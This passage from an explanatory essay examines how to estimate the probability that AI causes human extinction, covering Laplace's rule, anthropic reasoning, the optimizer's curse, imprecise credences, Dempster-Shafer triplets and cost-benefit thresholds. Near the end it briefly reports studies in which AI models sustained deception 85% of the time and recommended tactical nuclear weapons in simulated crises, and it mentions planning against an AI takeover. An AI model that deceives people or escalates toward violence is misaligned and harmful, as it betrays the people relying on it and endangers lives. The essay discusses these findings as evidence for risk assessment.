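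There are 74 years left until 2100, so m is 74. The choice of n is up to the forecaster.

| Start counting from | Years so far | Chance of extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| The release of ChatGPT in 2022 | 4 | 94% |
| The start of AI research in 1956 | 70 | 51% |
| The origin of our species | 300,000 | 0.025% |

The 51% figure contains almost no information about AI. The rule gives the same chance of causing human extinction by 2100 to anything else that began in 1956, including the Eurovision Song Contest. Most of the number comes from the starting assumption. With no evidence, the rule puts the chance of extinction over 74 years at 74/75, or nearly 99%, because it treats an annual risk of 50% as just as plausible as a tiny one. Another common starting assumption, which puts more weight on annual risks near 0% and 100%, gives 30%.

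The 0.025% is a more sensible figure for dangers that have existed all along, such as volcanoes. As an estimate for AI, it assumes that the annual risk is the same now as it was in the Stone Age, which is what people dispute. Counting from 1956 has a similar problem, because for most of those years AI was far too weak to threaten anyone. Humanity has lived alongside superintelligence for zero years, and with n at zero the rule returns only its starting assumption.

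This is the reference class problem. Every event belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and no formula determines which class is right. For example, a forecaster can count technologies instead of years. If a thousand technologies have appeared without killing everyone, the rule gives a 1 in 1,002 chance that the next one will kill everyone. But someone who divides the same history into ten thousand technologies gets about 1 in 10,000.

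In most sciences, new evidence soon outweighs the initial estimate. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, point out that evidence about existential risk is so sparse that the initial estimate matters a great deal. They think even weak methods can be useful for choosing one. The weakest they discuss is the doomsday argument, which assumes that a person is equally likely to live at any point in human history. There is then a 2.5% chance that we live in the last 2.5% of it. If humanity is 200,000 years old, this means a 2.5% chance that it has less than about 5,100 years left.

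Laplace's rule gives the same answer for the same numbers, but a different version of the doomsday argument puts the chance of extinction in the next century at 20%.

### Can survivors learn from their own survival?

Anyone who looks back at history will find that humanity has survived, however dangerous the past was, because otherwise nobody would be alive to look. Researchers call the resulting gap in the record an anthropic shadow.

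Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists considered in a safety report whether its collisions could start a process that would destroy the Earth. They were reassured that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the planets and stars we can see. But even if such collisions often destroyed planets, the only observers would be on planets that had been lucky, and they would see much the same evidence as we do. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) reports that the collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this gap and corrected the argument in 2005. They used a model of when planets formed, since frequent disasters would leave most observers on planets that formed early, and calculated that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion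 per year.

People disagree about how far this reasoning goes. Suppose fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss. The prisoner's survival seems to be evidence that they meant to miss, because it was much more likely if they did, even though the prisoner wouldn't be alive to wonder about it otherwise. By the same logic, humanity's survival is evidence that the world is fairly safe. People who reject the comparison say that the prisoner existed before the shots and could have died, whereas we would never have been born if humanity had gone extinct long ago.

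That reply has little force for AI, because anyone over 70 has lived through the whole history of AI research and is in the prisoner's position. Humanity's survival is still only weak evidence that the risk is low, because 70 years is a short time. If AI had carried a 1% risk of extinction in each of those years, humanity would have had a 49% chance of reaching 2026. With an annual risk of 0.01%, the chance would have been 99%. Survival therefore favours the lower figure by only about 2 to 1.

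The dispute matters much more for the 300,000-year record. Anyone who thinks we can learn nothing from survival has to ignore that record, which would return Laplace's rule to its starting figure of nearly 99%.

Near misses can provide evidence that doesn't depend on who survived. If asteroids of a certain size have a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year, there is a 67% chance that none will hit it in a century, so a researcher who counts only impacts will probably underestimate the danger. Beard and colleagues cite Gordon Woo, who recommends also counting asteroids that passed close by. With AI, though, people would have to agree on which incidents came close to causing extinction, and that again requires judgement.

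### The chance that the argument is wrong

The collider report also illustrates a more general problem. Ord and colleagues point out that a scientific argument gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose someone's argument puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. The argument has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is 5%. The total is

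0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005,

or about 0.05%. That is 500 times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

Assuming a 1% chance of a serious flaw in a scientific argument is not especially pessimistic. One statistical study of biomedical papers estimated that between 0.1% and 1% would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of drug administrations, even though lives depend on it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The original collider argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give it a 0.3% chance of being wrong.

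Extremely small probabilities are hard to believe. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physrcist at an Oxford conference mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. The physics might justify such a number if it is right, but the chance that it is wrong must be far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

The same applies to Thorstad's one in five million for AI. If there is a 1% chance that his reasoning is flawed, and the risk would be 3% in that case, the total is 0.03%, or 1,500 times his figure. Very high estimates should fall for the same reason, while estimates in the middle hardly change. If someone's argument implies a 99% chance of doom, but they admit a 20% chance that it is wrong and would then put the risk at 5%, their overall estimate should be about 80%.

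The formula is hard to apply because, as Ord and colleagues admit, we usually have very little idea how likely a disaster is if the argument against it fails. A flaw in the argument also doesn't mean the danger is large. If the risk given a flawed argument were one in 100,000 instead of 5%, the total in the AI example would stay close to one in a million. The formula is a good reason to distrust a sceptic's estimate of one in a million, but it doesn't provide a reliable replacement.

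A second argument can help if it is independent of the first. Suppose a sceptic has two arguments that the risk is one in a million, each with a 1% chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments fail is 0.01%, and the total risk falls from 0.05% to about six in a million. Physicists took this approach with the Large Hadron Collider, arguing separately that black holes would evaporate and that, if they were stable, they would already have destroyed dense stars that we can still see. AI sceptics also have several arguments, but if they all assume that the world changes slowly, they could all fail together.

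People can easily take this kind of modesty too far, a mistake titotal calls humility bias. In titotal's example, Ed knows little about volcanoes and is asked for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. He thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that it won't happen, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's answer is about 700 times too high.

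One forum post argued that it would be overconfident to put the chance of somebody deliberately steering an asteroid into the Earth this century below 1 in 10,000. titotal replies that hardly anyone wants to kill billions of people, that such a project would need many collaborators, and that hitting the Earth is harder than missing it. Those are specific reasons for confidence, and anyone who uses a 5% "if I'm wrong" figure for AI should have specific reasons for it too.

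Estimates of extinction risk can also be further off than most guesses because the probability has no natural lower limit. Someone who has no idea of Tanzania's population can still rule out ten people and 20 billion. Common sense doesn't rule out an extinction probability of 10% or one in a trillion, so a careless guess could be wrong by a factor of a million. Familiar biases can therefore cause larger errors. Films can make a disaster seem likelier than it is, while the habit of expecting tomorrow to resemble today can make it seem less likely.

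### Are the largest estimates too high?

When estimates contain large errors, the highest ones are especially likely to be too high. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) applies this effect, called the optimizer's curse, to existential risk. Suppose threat A has a 0.25% chance of causing extinction and threat B has a 1% chance. A researcher estimates B almost correctly at 1.1% but overestimates A eightfold, at 2%. A then ranks first because of the error. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often whoever overvalued the item most, so sensible bidders offer less than they think it is worth.

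titotal built a simulation to see how large the effect could be. It works in three steps:

1. Each of 100 threats gets a random true probability of at least one in ten million. High values are rare, and every tenfold increase in the probability makes it ten times less likely that a threat exceeds it.
2. The simulation multiplies each true probability by a random error. About 68% of the time, the error is no more than a factor of 100 in either direction, a size that titotal based on the spread of experts' answers in surveys.
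3. It picks the threat with the highest estimate and compares that estimate with the truth.

In the median run, the top estimate was about 60,000 times too high. A threat that seemed to have roughly a 1% chance of wiping out humanity typically had a true chance of around one in a million.

The result depends heavily on the simulation's settings. With 10 threats instead of 100, the top estimate was about a thousand times too high. Every tenfold increase in the typical error raised the overestimate about a hundredfold. But even when the simulated researchers underestimated all threats by an average factor of 1,000, the top estimate was still about ten times too high.

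The curse also exaggerates speculative threats more than well-studied ones, because their estimates vary more. In another version, estimates were typically off by a factor of 10 for the well-studied half of the threats and a factor of 100 for the speculative half. The top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-studied one, but the well-studied one was actually four times as dangerous as the speculative one. For comparison, Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* rates the existential risk from AI 100 times as high as the risk from nuclear war.

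A reader objected that titotal's choice of parameters fully explains the results, and a short calculation supports this. With the default settings, each threat has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of having a true probability above 1%. The chance that none of the 100 threats is that dangerous is therefore 99.9%, so any estimate above 1% is almost certainly a mistake. Someone who thinks the arguments about AI are strong will reject the 1 in 100,000 assumption. titotal calls the power law the most doubtful part of the model, since most of the evidence for it compares large and small events of one kind, such as earthquakes, rather than different kinds of threat.

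A simpler model makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose that on a base-10 logarithmic scale, true risks follow a bell curve centred on one in a million, with a typical spread of T, and that estimates have a typical error of E. The best correction moves an estimate toward one in a million, keeping T²/(T² + E²) of the original distance. An estimate of 1% is four units above the centre. If T is 1 and E is 2, the correction keeps a fifth of that distance, and the corrected risk is about six in a million. If T is 2 and E is 1, it keeps four fifths, and the corrected risk is 0.16%. The size of the curse therefore depends on how much true risks vary compared with the errors in people's estimates, and nobody has measured either for human extinction.

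titotal replied with a new set of simulations in which true risks varied more and errors were smaller. The top threat was still overestimated more than a hundredfold in the median run.

Another commenter doubted that the curse explains much of the concern about AI, because people like Hinton and Bengio became worried after looking at how AI was progressing and finding the arguments convincing, not by ranking a long list of threats. titotal answers that people are asked about AI rather than supervolcanoes because somebody else had already ranked AI highly, and that they may share that person's mistakes. There is some evidence of this kind of influence among people who work on AI safety, but it is a weaker explanation for the views of thousands of AI researchers, most of whom had thought little about the subject.

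The curse is a good reason to lower an estimate that somebody chose because it was the highest on a long list. But dividing every p(doom) by 50,000 would be a mistake. It would turn the AI specialists' 3% into about one in 1.7 million, based only on settings that titotal says could be wrong by orders of magnitude. The 3% is also a median, so some individual errors have already cancelled out, though any error the specialists share remains.

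### How well do the existing methods work?

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard. Nearly half of their sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

They rated ten methods on four criteria. The table shows seven of the methods.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness for decisions |
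|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments, such as the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Simple models and extrapolation | Low | Low | High | Low |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured expert panels | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Bayesian networks, which map how events affect one another | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
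| Adapted scientific models, such as climate models | High | High | Very low | High |

The ratings are informal, but there is some evidence behind them. In one case, two sets of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the risk that influenza experiments would cause a pandemic, but they chose such different inputs that their estimates differed by a factor of more than 10 million.

For AI, Beard and colleagues recommended structured panels, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasons and then revise. A good interviewer can also get more from experts than a questionnaire can. When David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people, many denied that it could happen. He asked them what fundamental reason ruled it out and what such a disease would have to be like. In the end, only one still called it impossible, giving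 as the reason that public health services would always stop it in time.

The 2022 forecasting tournament had much in common with what Beard and colleagues recommended, but its structure couldn't supply the missing evidence about AI.

In GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, his summary of a 2020 paper, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute points out that the methods rated as giving the best results are also rated the hardest to use. Beard, Rowe and Fox accept this in *Existential Risk Assessment*, their reply to him, but think researchers could easily make their work both better and easier. For example, they write in their original review that a few hours of training with free tools can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, yet few of the people who had published their own estimates of existential risk said they had done any.

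Baum also questions whether the effort is always worthwhile. A probability matters only if it could change a decision, and a measure that reduces the risk with no downside is worth taking whatever the probability. He adds that decision-makers often care less about the final number than about what they can learn from the analysis behind it.

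## Is it better to give a range, or no probability at all?

When the evidence is too thin to support any particular number, a person can give a range, report how much evidence there is on each side, or decline to give a number.

### A range instead of a number

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger who pulls three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It would be odd to insist on 18%, 54% or 91% as the probability that the next object is toothpaste. The philosopher James Joyce and others conclude that a person's credence in such cases should be a set of probabilities, such as everything from 10% to 80%. Joyce calls these imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence". On this view, the evidence itself is the problem, so even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power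 should give a range.

The standard way to update a range of probabilities on new evidence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, is to update each probability in it separately. Suppose someone's range for extinction from AI is 0.1% to 20%, and researchers publish a finding that is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause extinction as if it isn't. The range becomes 1% to 71%, which is as wide as before in log-odds. Evidence that multiplies the odds by the same factor across the whole range can't narrow it by that measure, so someone who starts with a wide range can still have one after a long time.

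Elga thinks perfectly rational people would never have imprecise credences, because there is no good rule for basing choices on such credences. He imagines someone being offered two bets, one right after the other, on a claim such as "it will rain tomorrow". Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5, so it would be foolish to reject both.

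People with a single probability never make the mistake of rejecting both bets, because Bet A is attractive at any probability of rain below 60% and Bet B at any probability above 40%. But suppose someone's range is 10% to 80%. At 80%, Bet A loses $5 on average, and at 10%, Bet B loses $7.50. If people may make any choice that looks best at some probability in their range, this person may reject both bets.

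Elga considers several stricter rules and finds fault with each. People could act on the midpoint of their range, here 45%, but then evidence too vague to settle a probability would still determine exactly what they should pay for a bet. Their range could narrow to fit whatever they have just done, but then putting on a raincoat would make them more confident of rain. They could also plan to take Bet B after rejecting Bet A. But if they care only about money, Bet B offers the same gains and losses whether or not they rejected Bet A, so Elga sees no reason to treat it differently.

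In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reply that Elga assumes too much and that people with imprecise credences can make sensible sequences of choices. In *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, Mahtani (2016) explains one version of this reply, in which people follow a rule called maximin. They choose the option whose lowest expected value, across all the probabilities in their range, is highest. Under this rule, they would reject either bet if it were offered alone. But if they know that both bets are coming, they can see that after taking Bet A they would take Bet B to guarantee the $5, and that after rejecting Bet A they would reject Bet B too. Their choice is therefore between $5 and nothing, so they take both bets.

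Mahtani rejects this reply because it relies on people predicting their own later choices. She argues that imprecise credences make betting behaviour unstable, and therefore unpredictable. She thinks imprecise credences may still be defensible, but that defending them would be difficult.

Maximin has another drawback when applied to extinction risk. If someone's range is 0.1% to 20%, the rule makes them judge every protective measure as if the risk were 20%. If they add one pessimist's estimate of 99% to the range, they have to act as if the risk were 99%.

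Elga's argument is about perfect reasoners, and he explicitly sets aside human limitations. A non-specialist who can't work out anything more exact can honestly answer "somewhere between 1% and 10%". *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* recommends that most people answer this way. But a range can be ambiguous, because it could describe the probabilities a person finds defensible, the published estimates they trust, or where they expect their own view to end up after more study.

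### Belief and Plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a different way to express uncertainty. In Lohn's example, you have seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so you can be 1/6 (17%) certain of rolling a star. As many as four faces could have stars, so a star is 4/6 (67%) plausible. A third of the faces you have seen have stars, so 1/3 (33%) is a reasonable estimate of the probability.

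Lohn calls the 17% Belief and the 67% Plausibility, terms from a branch of mathematics called Dempster–Shafer theory. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim. Plausibility is 100% minus the strength of the evidence against the claim. The gap between them represents ignorance, which here comes from the three unseen faces.

Evidence for a claim can leave us largely ignorant of whether it is true without counting against it. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The jury has 80% Belief in Mustard's guilt but no Belief in his innocence, because an unreliable witness could still have named the right man.

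For AI, Lohn suggests describing an expert's view with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C and Plausibility is C + I. To get a probability, Lohn divides C by C + N. For the die, C, N and I are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, so the probability is 1/3, as before.

An expert who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% could have very different triplets in mind:

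| Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability, C/(C + N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to know everything relevant and thinks a catastrophe is fairly unlikely. An expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] knows almost nothing either way. A government might reasonably respond to the second expert by funding research first. Lohn adds that some experts who say 25% may mean [0.25, 0, 0.75], which represents some evidence for a catastrophe and none against it. They would be using "probability" to mean what he calls Belief.

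The conversion to a probability is the weakest part of the scheme. Because the formula leaves out I, it treats the unknown evidence as if it resembled the known evidence. For [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], it gives 25%, based only on the 0.4% of the evidence that is known. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would give 50%. If an expert has slight evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, the formula gives 100%.

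The triplets are more useful for showing where people disagree. Lohn shows that a sceptic at 0.1% and a worried expert at 25% could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%. The sceptic's triplet could be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried expert's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would agree about the evidence for a catastrophe and disagree only about the strength of the evidence against it. Lohn doubts that this describes the two sides of the 2023 adversarial collaboration, though, because the concerned group also cited evidence for a catastrophe.

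### Combining two experts' triplets

Lohn also explains how to combine experts who have independent evidence. Suppose one is 15% certain of a catastrophe and the other 20%, and the rest is ignorance rather than evidence against a catastrophe. Their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%.

If each expert instead puts the remaining weight on no catastrophe, the two partly contradict each other. They agree on a catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives 0.03/0.71 = 4.2%, the same as multiplying the experts' odds. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

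An analyst who thinks each expert is only 30% reliable can multiply C and N by 0.3 and move the rest to ignorance. If the experts have merely read the same articles, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of each entry across the triplets and rescales the results to sum to 1.

| How the analyst reads "15%" and "20%" | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
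| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
| As above, but each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster's | 7.8% | 58% |
| As above, but each expert is 30% reliable | Yager's | 7.6% | 59% |
| As above, but each expert is 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

So the same two answers can produce a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. Asking the experts for full triplets would remove some of this variation, but someone would still have to choose a rule for combining them. Suppose one expert is 99% certain of a catastrophe and another is 99% certain that there won't be one. Dempster's rule gives a 50% Belief in a catastrophe with no ignorance, as if the experts had studied the matter thoroughly and found it evenly balanced. Yager's rule gives 98% ignorance, which seems a better description.

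Lohn admits that no rule is always best and that some give paradoxical results. He also accepts that Belief and Plausibility, like probability, are attempts "to quantify the unknowable", and that policymakers should be just as sceptical of them. Belief and Plausibility might even be less accurate, because analysts have had more practice with probabilities. His main aim is clearer communication, so he wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, and also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe, which is useful to know even if no one calculates a triplet.

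### The case for giving no number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't use these numbers because, in a liberal democracy, the state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. If a government bans companies from publishing powerful AI models for anyone to use, it leaves everybody who would have benefited from them worse off. Those people can reasonably reject a forecaster's unexplained estimate of 10%.

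This is a good reason for governments not to rely on a bare number, but it applies to both sides. AI companies also impose a risk on people who never agreed to it, and their belief that the risk is acceptable is just as controversial. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants restrictions. That seems fair if leaving the companies alone harms nobody, but the two sides disagree about whether that is true.

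They also recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would help even if the risk is negligible. One reader asked whether the policies should also help if the risk is high. A policy chosen because it is harmless if the risk is 0.01% could be far too weak if the risk is 20%.

They also complain that numbers don't communicate much. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which bewildered experts. But without the number, nobody would have noticed that she and the experts meant different things by "optimist".

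Yudkowsky objects that most people have no training in calibration, so they can't give a meaningful number. He thinks that forcing vague intuitions into numbers may distort those intuitions, and he avoids doing it himself. He also complains that p(doom) has become a badge of identity, like an astrological sign, and that it doesn't show how much the danger depends on what people do.

He would rather ask, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" The answers reveal more about how a person thinks the world works. One commenter on the post recalls an argument about free speech that made no progress until the participants discussed specific rules for social media, on which they quickly agreed.

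But other commenters found the question unclear. It doesn't specify who would carry out the policy, or whether several partial measures could count. One asked whether "prevent" means reducing the chance of extinction to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero, so the question may need a probability after all. The question is also harder than the original for a non-specialist, who would have to know which policies work.

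Another commenter argued that people trying to prevent an AI takeover need rough probabilities to choose between plans. The useful ones are mostly conditional, such as the chance of a takeover if the leading company is three years ahead of its rivals and has time to be careful. This is partly consistent with Yudkowsky's view, since such probabilities depend on what people do, but it is a reason to ask for better probabilities rather than none.

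### When 1% and 20% call for the same action

A measure is worth its cost if

probability of extinction × share of the risk it removes × loss from extinction > cost.

Suppose a country of 100 million people values preventing one death at $10 million, so losing everyone would cost $1,000 trillion. It is considering a research programme that would cost $0.1 trillion and remove a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI, and a long pause in AI development that would cost $20 trillion and remove half of the risk.

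| Probability of extinction | Expected benefit of the research | Expected benefit of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.01 trillion | $0.05 trillion |
| 1% | $1 trillion | $5 trillion |
| 20% | $20 trillion | $100 trillion |

A measure breaks even when the probability of extinction equals its cost divided by the product of the loss from extinction and the share of the risk it removes. That probability is 0.1% for the research and 4% for the pause. People with estimates of 1% and 20% can therefore both support the research without settling their disagreement, but they should disagree about the pause, which is worthwhile only at 20%.

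A range is precise enough for a decision if it lies entirely on one side of the threshold. A range of 0.2% to 3% is high enough to justify the research and too low to justify the pause. If the range includes the threshold, the person needs more evidence or a way to reduce the range to one number, and the decision can depend on which method they choose. For example, the two groups' medians in the adversarial collaboration pool to about 10% or 1.7%, depending on the pooling rule. If those were estimates of extinction, only the 10% would justify the pause.

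### How much spending a given risk justifies

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones makes a fuller calculation of this kind. He starts from the value US agencies place on a life, about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output in the Covid pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

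The best amount to spend differs from what people are willing to pay, because the spending may not reduce the risk. Jones's baseline assumes a one-time 1% risk of extinction after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part, and each further dollar removes less than the one before. The model counts only people already alive.

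With these assumptions and a 1% risk, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years. The figure falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5% and rises to 23.2% if the risk is 2%. Putting a 20% risk into the same formula gives about 46%. So a twentyfold increase in the risk only about triples the spending.

At a risk of 0.1%, however, the best amount to spend is zero. The first dollar spent buys about $4 worth of safety when the risk is 1%, but only about 40 cents' worth when it is 0.1%. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about a quarter of 1%. The difference between 0.1% and 1% therefore matters more for deciding whether to spend anything than the difference between 1% and 20%.

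Nobody knows how much a dollar of spending reduces the risk, and Jones treats this as uncertain too. He ran 10 million simulations with random values for the main assumptions, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, but in 33% it was zero. These shares partly reflect the ranges he chose, and a reader who thinks the risk is probably below 0.1%, or that money can't do much about it, would get zero far more often.

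Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, even without counting the value of future generations. They think democratic governments can't rely on that value, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. Their analysis avoids one controversial belief that citizens could reject, but it still needs a probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor object to.

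### Would this justify attention to any imagined danger?

Someone who can say only that the risk is between 0.2% and 20% can't tell whether the pause is worthwhile. But they can tell that the research programme is, because the whole range is above its threshold of 0.1%. To justify doing nothing, they would have to be confident that the risk is below 0.1%.

One worry is that this reasoning would apply to anything. If Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody could prove them wrong, but they point out that nobody should take the claim seriously without evidence.

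The worry is justified if the argument relies on ignorance alone. A danger that nobody knows anything about has the triplet [0, 0, 1], so its Plausibility is 100%. Lohn suggests that "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" may motivate more aggressive policy on AI, but a made-up danger could have an even higher Plausibility.

Probabilities are a better safeguard because they limit how many dangers a person can take seriously at once. Suppose someone thinks of a thousand independent ways humanity could die out this century and gives each a 1% chance because they can't rule it out. Together, those estimates imply a 0.004% chance that humanity survives. Most dangers a person can imagine must therefore be extremely unlikely, and putting one at 1% requires specific evidence.

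There is some evidence of this kind for AI. Companies are trying to build the systems that people worry about, and the median AI researcher gives a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Lohn mentions one study in which models kept up a deception 85% of the time, and another in which they recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. He stresses that experts still don't know how people would respond to such behaviour in a real crisis. This evidence is far from enough to establish a figure of 5%, but nobody has comparable evidence about an alien landing.

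A sceptic with specific reasons to think the risk is very low can reject even the research programme. Thorstad's estimate is below the 0.1% threshold even after the allowance for flawed reasoning raised it to 0.03%. So the argument works against people who ignore AI because the numbers are vague, but not against people who have examined the case for worrying and found it weak.

It also matters whether anyone knows how to reduce the danger. Nobody can name a programme that would make an alien attack less likely, so spending would remove almost none of the risk, and the threshold is very high. AI developers can at least test their systems and delay releasing them. But precautions can backfire, as Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI would, and a measure that increases the risk isn't worth taking at any probability.
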